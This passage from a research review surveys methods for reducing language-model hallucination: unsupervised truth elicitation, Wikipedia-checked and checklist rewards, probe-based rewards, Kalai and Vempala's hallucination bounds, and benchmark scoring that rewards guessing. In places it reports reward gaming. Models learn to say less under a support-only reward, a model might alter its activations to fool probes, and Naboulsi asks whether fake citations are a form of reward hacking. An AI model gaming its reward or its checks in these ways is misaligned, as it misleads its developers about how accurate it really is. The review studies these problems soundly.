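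The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a search might still find one that tracks truth first. To test this, the researchers ended each prompt about a film review with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and in many runs they perfectly distinguished the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of the film from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

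The Alice example is more worrying for factual accuracy than the banana example, because a popular misconception is also an opinion that appears in the text. A probe that tracked what most people say would be both consistent and confident. On a model trained on the bear corpus, such a probe would presumably accept that bears are secretly robots.

### Labels that predict one another

A later method asks more of the labels than consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a base model and a set of unlabelled statements, such as possible answers to TruthfulQA's questions. (Jiaxin Wen also led the study of misleading answers described in the last section.) Their program labels about eight statements "true" or "false" at random. It then picks another statement, shows the model the labels so far and takes whichever label the model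 finds more probable. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, the program changes one or both. It scores the whole set by

score = α × sum of log P(each label | all the others) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A change that raises the score stays. A change that lowers it stays only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on, which helps the search to escape from a poor start. The program can also return to a statement and relabel it. At the end, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

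If all the labels follow one concept that the model has learned, the model should be able to predict each label from the rest. Calling every statement true would also make the labels predictable, so the program needs a rule against contradictions. For TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be true.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama base models trained on labels from different sources, next to the best results from contrast-consistent search.

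| Task | Benchmark's or raters' labels | Labels from the new search | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

The first figure in the last row is for labels from human raters, with one rater per comparison. The test was to predict the majority view of four raters, and the model's own labels led to better predictions than the human labels did.

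The first row matters most for Nelson's claim. Nobody had rated the base model's answers, and when researchers simply asked base models to judge statements, they often did no better than guessing. Yet the model had evidently learned from text which popular beliefs are false, and it could be trained to identify them using labels it generated itself. Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true". They repeated the search on a file with the correct labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

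TruthfulQA has been online since 2021, and the researchers couldn't check whether Llama's training text included it. Turner showed that TruthfulQA's answer options also contain patterns that reveal the right one, and a search for predictable labels might use those patterns. With the smaller Llama model (8 billion parameters), the method did somewhat worse than the correct labels.

The team, mostly from Anthropic, also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as one trained with the company's human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which was presumably trained using human ratings.

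The method fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a task in which, of two poems, the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance.

The search would also fail if the model lacked the relevant facts. Suppose the statements include "Tomas drowns" and "Tomas survives", about the invented novel *The Ferry at Orrin*. The rule against contradictions allows at most one of them to be labelled "true". If the model has learned nothing about the plot, either choice fits the other labels equally well, so the search in effect picks one at random, and the model then trains on the result.

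Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are. They tested several methods on harder datasets, including contrast-consistent search and a less computationally demanding relative of Wen's method. One dataset contained political statements assessed by a fact-checking site. Most methods sorted these by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Another mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer, to test whether the methods would show low confidence in their labels for the opinions. A third had far more examples of one kind than the other. No method handled any of these problems reliably. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped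 only partly.

A model can also compare its own attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, examined wrong answers in which a small model's written reasoning had gone wrong. In nearly 70% of them, the model had misstated a fact that it got right when asked about it separately. This resembles the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models store many facts they fail to recall. Hu's team therefore rewarded steps that agreed with the model's other attempts, and gave more weight to attempts that had reached the right final answer. Average scores on maths and hallucination tests were 1.8% higher than the baseline's. The method still needs an answer key to tell which attempts were right.

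### Checking claims against a text

When a model makes the same error every time, comparing its answers with each other can't reveal the error, but comparing them with an encyclopedia article can. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on labels that a program had derived from Wikipedia.

A Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. The researchers scored each biography with FActScore, the claim-checking method of Min and colleagues. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out the claims and the person's Wikipedia article to check them. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair counted as preferred, so the 296 people yielded up to 13,320 preferences.

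Tian and colleagues cite figures from Min's team showing that professional checkers needed about nine minutes per biography and charged about $2,000 for 505 of them. At those rates, checking the 2,960 training biographies would have taken about 444 hours and cost about $11,700. A company could easily pay that once, but reinforcement learning produces new answers at every step, and each of them needs checking.

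The team trained on the preferences with direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It needs no reward model, for a reason that follows from the exact optimum of RLHF given earlier. At that optimum, an answer's reward equals β × log(new probability / old probability) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the predicted chance that answer A is preferred to answer B is

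P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(new A / old A) − log(new B / old B)])).

Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. If β is 0.5 and the model has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula gives a two-thirds chance that A is preferred. If the program nearly always picks A, training would raise the probability of A further relative to that of B.

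Tian and colleagues compared the models trained on Wikipedia-based scores with Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. On people and illnesses that were not in the training data, their share of false claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. They also made more correct claims than they had after imitation alone, so they weren't just saying less. However, the researchers used FActScore for both training and testing, and every subject had a Wikipedia article.

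They also tried a version without any reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. An ambiguous question could lower that score misleadingly. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", for example, could draw both "cello" and "basketball" even if the model can reliably name his instrument. This version narrowly failed to achieve both more correct claims and fewer false ones.

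Later work has varied the source of the verdicts. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trains summarisers in the same way, but with preferences from several automatic scores instead of one. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, used a made-up task so that they didn't have to judge real text. They gave a model a list of random names and asked for, say, the first five that start with E, so that a program could spot any name that wasn't on the list.

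Training on names could reduce unsupported content in real tasks, such as summarising meetings and medical consultations, but the result depended on the model and on what the researchers trained. They also trained the models to keep answering ordinary questions as before. At the start, GPT-4 found unsupported content in 25.8% of answers from the model Orca. This fell to 18.3% when the researchers trained only an addition to the model's standing instructions, but rose to 31.5% when they trained the whole network, even though the automatic labels were accurate. Both approaches slightly lowered the rate for another model, Vicuna, from 35.9% to between 33% and 34%.

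The check that needs the least computation counts words. In Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Math and Code*, a small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counts how often their words occur close together in Wikipedia. A sentence with no matches gets a reward of −0.2, one with fewer than five gets −0.1, and one with at least 20 gets 0.1. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20. With both rewards, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA, which tests recall of popular and obscure facts, rose from 21.5% to 27.6%.

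The count doesn't measure how the subject and object are related, so "Marta saves Tomas" and "Marta drowns Tomas" would get the same reward. This signal would miss the errors that reminded Nelson of Mad Libs, and it would penalise true sentences about a novel that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Fan and colleagues treat the counts as noisy and rely on the answer key to keep training on course.

### Guessing and silence

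Automatic rewards, like human ratings, must include a score for not answering. *TruthRL*'s three-way reward, described earlier, scores expressions of uncertainty separately from errors, so a model can score higher by declining than by guessing.

Fan's team, by contrast, gave wrong answers, refusals and empty answers the same penalty. A guess is then never penalized more than a refusal, which suits tests that count only correct answers. In the same experiments, longer training with a rival method meant to teach a model the limits of its knowledge made Qwen3-4B refuse more often without making it more accurate.

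The usual reward for reasoning problems, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, has the same effect as Fan's equal penalties. Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement fine-tuning can make a model less likely to abstain, which they call a "hallucination tax". *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this tax as one reason to design rewards carefully. If raters have taught a model to say "I don't know", later training without raters may undo that.

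A reward that penalizes only false claims has the opposite fault. Wang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 if every sentence of its answer was supported and 0 otherwise. Half of their 4,000 training prompts came with a document that the model had to keep to. The rest were open questions, for which a judge model relied on general knowledge.

Suppose that each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with 16 claims then earns the reward 44% of the time, one with five claims 77% and one with a single claim 95%. The easiest way to increase the reward is therefore to say less, and the models learned to do this. In early runs with one of them, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

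Their remedy is a checklist for each question, which they call a rubric. It lists the points a good answer must cover and some optional ones. An answer earns up to 0.8 for the required points, in proportion to how many it covers. It can earn the other 0.2, for optional points, only if it covers all the required ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer |
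|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

When rewarded for support alone, the model made fewer errors but left more out. When rewarded for the checklist alone, it included more information, but more than nine in ten answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The reward in the last row combines the two, as 0.5 × support + 0.4 × checklist score + 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. This improves on the original model in both support and coverage, but loses most of the support gained by rewarding support alone.

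A checklist for *The Ferry at Orrin* with five required points and two optional ones shows how the combination changes the incentives. The single sentence "Marta Vell runs a ferry" covers one required point, for a checklist score of 0.16. A full summary with one of the optional points scores 0.9. Leaving aside the small term for the judge's preference, the single sentence earns a total reward of 0.56, and the full summary earns 0.86 if it contains no error and 0.36 if it does. The full summary therefore has the higher expected reward when its chance of being free of errors is above about 41%. A reward for support alone would never favour the full summary, but the combined reward does, though only if the model has learned the plot well.

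The accuracy lost by adding a checklist to the reward depends on the model and the exact mixture. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, giving support and the checklist equal weight raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 49.9%, close to the 51.2% reached with support alone. The checklist score also rose, but the model's creative writing got worse, which is why the researchers prefer the three-part reward.

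None of the rewards helped on biographies written from memory. Training changed how much the models wrote, but the share of answers with every sentence supported stayed near zero throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what the models had learned about the people, which training on rewards couldn't fill.

### Using the network's own signals as a reward

Burns used probes only to read the network, but later researchers used them to train it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of language models. Their paper, *Features as Rewards* (2026), reports 58% fewer hallucinations from Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

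Unlike Burns's probes, theirs learned from labels. Gemma wrote long answers to questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out every checkable statement, looked it up on the web and labelled it supported or hallucinated. The researchers trained one probe to find checkable statements from Gemma's activations and another to predict Gemini's labels for them.

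When the second probe flagged a statement, the system prompted Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini also graded examples of these responses, and two more probes were trained to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. Their predictions, multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on the subject, served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

A model under training might change its activations to get better scores from the probes, without improving its answers. The researchers therefore fed Gemma's responses to a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes to that copy. This seems to have worked, although they say that more training might change the result.

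The 58% figure is for the whole system, not the trained model alone. For each flagged statement, Gemma writes 32 responses. The system decides by majority vote whether to maintain, retract or correct the statement, then uses the response of that type with the highest predicted reward.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false statements to begin with | 10 |
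| Corrections inserted in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged statements themselves | 13 |

More than half the effect comes from Gemma having its own corrections in context as it continues writing. Without reinforcement learning, the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% with the same probes and the same way of inserting corrections. Even in the full system, the probes detected only 56% of the hallucinations, and Gemma handled 42% of the detected ones badly.

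The result is useful within these limits. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable statements on average, against 63.6 before training, so the 10% improvement didn't come from saying less. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,000. They also had Gemma grade its own corrections in words, on a scale of 1 to 10. With 256 attempts, the corrections it graded highest resolved the error almost 15 percentage points less often than those the probes chose. The activations evidently contain information about accuracy that the model's stated judgements don't fully reflect, as the work of Kadavath and colleagues would suggest.

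Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final test. If it regularly misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the same mistake and the test won't show it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### The human work that remains

People contributed to all of these experiments, but only those that used human labels as a comparison got their main training signal from people picking the better of two answers.

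| Method | Source of the labels | Human input that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A statement and its negation can't both be true | Balanced sets of questions, and known answers to decide which side of the line is true |
| Wen and colleagues | Labels that the model can predict from one another | A description of the task, rules about contradictions, and a check that the model found the intended concept |
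| Hu and colleagues | Agreement between the model's attempts | Answer keys |
| Tian and colleagues | Wikipedia, or agreement between repeated answers | The articles, and the human ratings behind GPT-3.5 |
| Jones and colleagues | Lists of names that a program generates | The design of the task, after two others had failed |
| Fan and colleagues | Word counts in Wikipedia, and answer keys | The articles and keys, and the choice to penalise refusals like errors |
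| Wang and colleagues | Judge models and checklists that other models wrote | Source documents, and the weights for support and coverage |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemini's verdicts after a web search | Web pages, checks of the verdicts, and a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions |

The last entry involves a human decision that is easy to overlook because it takes the form of a setting. How often a model should retract a statement rather than correct it depends on how many of the right answers it has learned. Prasad's team fixed the ratio of retractions to corrections in advance, partly because retractions are easier to learn and might otherwise have crowded out corrections. People have to choose such numbers, just as they have to decide how much worse an error is than an "I don't know".

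A model that learns from a judge model's verdicts may also inherit some human feedback, because companies trained most of the judges, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini, partly on people's ratings. The searches that start from a base model largely avoid this, so Wen's result on TruthfulQA is the strongest evidence here against the view that only raters can teach a model to prefer truth to popular error. Even so, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such searches, describes the full training process as semi-supervised, although the search itself uses no labels. Wen and colleagues also expect people to keep writing the principles an assistant should follow and checking how it interprets them.

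Programs now do much of the repetitive work of comparing answers and checking claims against a page. People still write the pages and answer keys, decide what counts as a good answer, and check the automatic judges. A capable base model may need little more than a well-chosen task to avoid repeating popular misconceptions, because its training text already contains the corrections.

However, if no accurate account of an obscure novel such as *The Ferry at Orrin* exists, there is nothing to check the model's answers against, even for a judge with web access. Somebody has to read the book, but that reader doesn't have to rate any answers. One accurate plot summary could serve both as training text and as the reference for checking thousands of answers, and it would be content in Nelson's sense rather than feedback.

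## 2023 to 2026: errors that remain, and scoring rules that reward guessing

A model asked about a fact missing from its training text can guess or abstain. Since 2023 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala have tried to work out how often pretraining should lead a model to guess wrongly, even if every sentence in its training text is true. With two colleagues at OpenAI, they also argue that models keep guessing after further training because the best-known tests reward guessing.

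### Facts that follow no pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them a reasonable probability. But if the model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false, because far more possible sentences of this kind are false than true. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, since nothing else in the training text would help a model work them out. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can get new sums right.

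The training data can be used to estimate how many arbitrary facts they lack. Suppose they contain 100 statements of someone's birthday, with ten for each of eight celebrities and one for each of 20 other people. If you remove a statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The next statement to come along should also have about a 20% chance of giving a new birthday. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The 20% is a share of statements. The share of people whose birthday appears only once is 20 out of 28, or 71%.

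According to the 2023 theorem, a calibrated model produces falsehoods at a rate at least equal to the share of one-offs, minus some terms that are usually small. One of these terms is large for birthdays. At 99% confidence, it is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term comes to 82 percentage points, and the theorem sets no minimum for the example above. It works better for lunches, which have far more possible falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without one of the theorem's assumptions about probabilities, the theorem also sets no minimum once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

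### From recognising answers to producing them

Kalai and colleagues made a more general argument in a 2025 preprint, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that can't recognise valid answers will also fail to produce them.

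To make this precise, they turn the model into a judge. It receives a mixture of answers, half of them valid ones from the kind of text it was trained on and half picked at random from a list of E plausible errors. If the model gives an answer a probability above 1/E, that counts as judging it valid. Otherwise it counts as judging it an error. The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

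The error rate is how often the model's own output is false, and the misclassification rate is how often it judges an answer wrongly. V is the number of valid answers. δ (delta) is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the answers above the threshold and the total probability of those same answers in the text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. An error that the model judges valid makes up 1/(2E) of the judge's test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/E. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

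The valid answers that the model judges to be errors make up some share m of the text, and so m/2 of the judge's test. The text's total probability below the threshold is therefore m, and the model's differs from it by at most δ, so the model's is at least m − δ. Valid answers account for at most V/E of this, because there are at most V of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least m − δ − V/E, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

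For example, suppose a model is asked for a person's birthday. People who write about this person always give the date, but none of their texts were in the training data. The model can give two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", or any of 364 wrong dates.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
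| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Abstains half the time, otherwise as above | 50% | 0.5 | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Always abstains | 50% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The model is equally bad at judging in all three rows, and it avoids errors only by giving up calibration. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, by the rescaling argument at the start, so a base model should behave as in the first row. Later training need not keep δ small. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean hallucination is inevitable.

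On this view, a chatbot should be less well calibrated to text than its base model. Kalai and Vempala interpret OpenAI's GPT-4 graphs this way, as a loss of calibration in exchange for fewer hallucinations, though they note that the graphs cover multiple-choice questions, not free text. But a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident, which doesn't prevent errors as abstaining does.

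Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem either. If a tenth of the texts about someone say that the writer doesn't know her birthday, a calibrated model that has never seen the date will abstain a tenth of the time and otherwise make one up. Its abstentions reflect what the writers knew rather than what it has learned, which is the same fault Schulman found in demonstrations written without regard to what a model has learned.

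### The bound for one-off facts

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues combine this argument with the Good–Turing estimate. If a share s of N training examples are one-offs, then with 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a good approximation when there are a great many training examples. Assuming perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of 18.9% with a billion examples, 7.7% with a million, and no useful minimum with 10,000. The bound can't be improved much, because they also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the share of facts that appear exactly once.

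In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the unavoidable errors are about facts the model never saw. The proof allows the model to memorise every fact it has seen, including those it saw once, and uses these one-off facts only to estimate how common the unseen ones are. The estimate also assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text. If users ask about little-known people more often than writers mention them, the error rate will be higher.

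### Does the bound apply to obscure plots?

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list and independently of the other answers. But the events in a plot are often connected. In the invented novel *The Ferry at Orrin*, a flood destroys the bridge, which makes it more likely that somebody will hire Marta's ferry. Readers of crime novels can often guess that a brother just out of prison will get into more trouble. A model can learn such patterns and guess better than chance, so its error rate could be below the bound. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model may hallucinate less about the lunches of people who always eat the same thing, because those lunches are predictable.

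The bound also depends on E, the number of possible errors. If the only question is whether Tomas drowns or survives, there is one possible error, so the term 2/E is 2 and the bound is useless. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions that don't allow abstention. With two options and no way of telling which is right, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

Nelson's examples don't fit the theorem well. *The Left Hand of Darkness* has a Wikipedia article and decades of reviews, so its main events are not one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in several places. Models were notorious for inventing titles anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network with limited capacity may fail to store them all. Kandpal's document counts better explain what Nelson saw, as does Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that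 a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. The theorem comes closer to fitting a novel whose ending nobody described in the training data.

No similar bound applies to summaries of a supplied text. If a program can check statements against the source, it can remove the false ones, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur.

The theory gives some support to a weaker version of Nelson's claim. Good text alone doesn't produce a model that avoids falsehoods, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that further training may be necessary for one-off facts. But, as Schulman argued, that training would teach the model when to abstain rather than supply the missing facts.

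### Tests on films and invented people

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which the *Nature* article cites. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the researchers controlled how often records were repeated. Such a model makes errors by joining parts of different records, for instance by crediting a film to another film's director.

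As the share of one-offs rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem permits a share this low, about half the share of one-offs, because the models also became less calibrated.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small neural networks on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer of the facts appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples. In the smallest network, repeating 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. But the effect depended on the type of network. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

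These figures cover statements that the models produced without being asked a question. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model more likely to produce facts it has learned well. That would help less when a user asks about a particular novel, because the user has already chosen the subject. The experiment supports the general relationship between one-offs, calibration and errors, but Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide and don't test the exact inequality. The check is also not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed it.

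### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Later training could teach a model to abstain on facts it hasn't learned, and the experiments described earlier show several ways to do this. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots still guess largely because of how developers compare them. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so the penalty L is zero and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

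"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten well-known tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, which probably covers "I don't know", and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A helpful answer that is partly made up can therefore score higher than honestly saying "I don't know".

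Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their results. This doesn't measure hallucination directly because, as with the Brier score used alone, wrong answers given with 0% confidence count as perfect.

Tests of two OpenAI models show how accuracy can hide a difference in reliability. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when a particular Mexican general was vice president. They then repeated the test, telling the models to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

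| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, o4-mini gives more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but also makes nearly four times as many errors. A penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. GPT-5-mini was also right to abstain, as only about one in ten of its guesses was correct when the instruction led it to answer most of the questions it would otherwise have declined. Its answer rate rose by 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by fewer than six.

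### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state how answers will be scored, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do.

To see what difference this makes, they tested whether each way of scoring would favour a simple method of reducing hallucinations. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran this in February 2026 with four models on all the SimpleQA questions. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the model alone and the second is with the consistency check.

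| Model | Accuracy, question only | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for every model but improves every score when wrong answers lose a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that the check reduced correct answers from 71% to 61% and wrong ones from 28% to 9%, so about two thirds of the answers it withheld were wrong.

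The middle column shows that penalising errors is enough to produce this reversal, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Penalising errors is an old idea, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Stating the penalty also helps because the models adjust to it. Without the check, all four scored higher when they knew the rule, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. An open rubric can also be used to ask for guesses. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

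The models didn't adjust nearly enough to higher penalties. When the prompt set a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done. Evidently, these models had only partly learned to abstain when told to.

### Objections and limits

The mathematics of the scoring argument is simple and hard to dispute, but the step from leaderboards to chatbot behaviour is weaker. The experiment shows which method a given score would favour, but it doesn't show that any developer rejected a method because of a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues themselves say in OpenAI's summary of the work that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but set the wrong incentives. Developers can also choose their own training rewards, and some of the research described earlier already penalises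 errors.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that the theory names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating them. His preregistered study tried to separate them with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some concerned well-known sources, some concerned real but obscure ones, and the rest had no correct source. Across 12 versions of open models, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for sources raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

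That seems to count against the idea that feedback makes models accurate, but the cause is uncertain. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it didn't. Models that have learned to follow instructions may simply supply citations when asked. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he says a proper test would have to change the reward during training. The fabrication rates may be somewhat overestimated, because the model that checked the citations sometimes failed to find real works.

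Other explanations of hallucination are compatible with this one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists raters' preference for answers that agree with them and a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' claim that hallucination is not inherent in language models, because a model that abstains fails to match the true answer without asserting a false one.

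Kalai and colleagues mention several limits of their approach. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states a penalty for wrong answers is less realistic than one that doesn't. The right penalty also depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Their scoring has only three categories, and none fits a hedged answer such as "I would guess". A plot summary would need a more detailed scheme.

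Three of the four people who wrote the *Nature* article worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. An explanation that blames the field's tests is convenient for OpenAI, whose chatbot makes things up. This doesn't affect the proofs, which anyone can check, and it matters little for the experiment, since the code is public and Google's model did better than OpenAI's. But it is a reason to want outside evidence on how much leaderboards influence training.

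### Where leading models stand

Some tests have begun to penalise errors. The *Nature* article cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis also has a net score, from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

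When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By the following spring, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. In the version launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version's harder questions lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

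The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis calculates it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted),

so it covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets ten right, 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 50%, although it makes more than four times as many errors.

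The published scores give a rough idea of what two of the leading models do, if the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

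Fable has learned or can recall more of the answers, but Carbon gives far fewer wrong ones. The two are about equally useful to someone who considers a wrong answer about half as bad as a correct answer is good. Carbon is the better choice for users who mind errors more than that, and Fable for those who mind them less.

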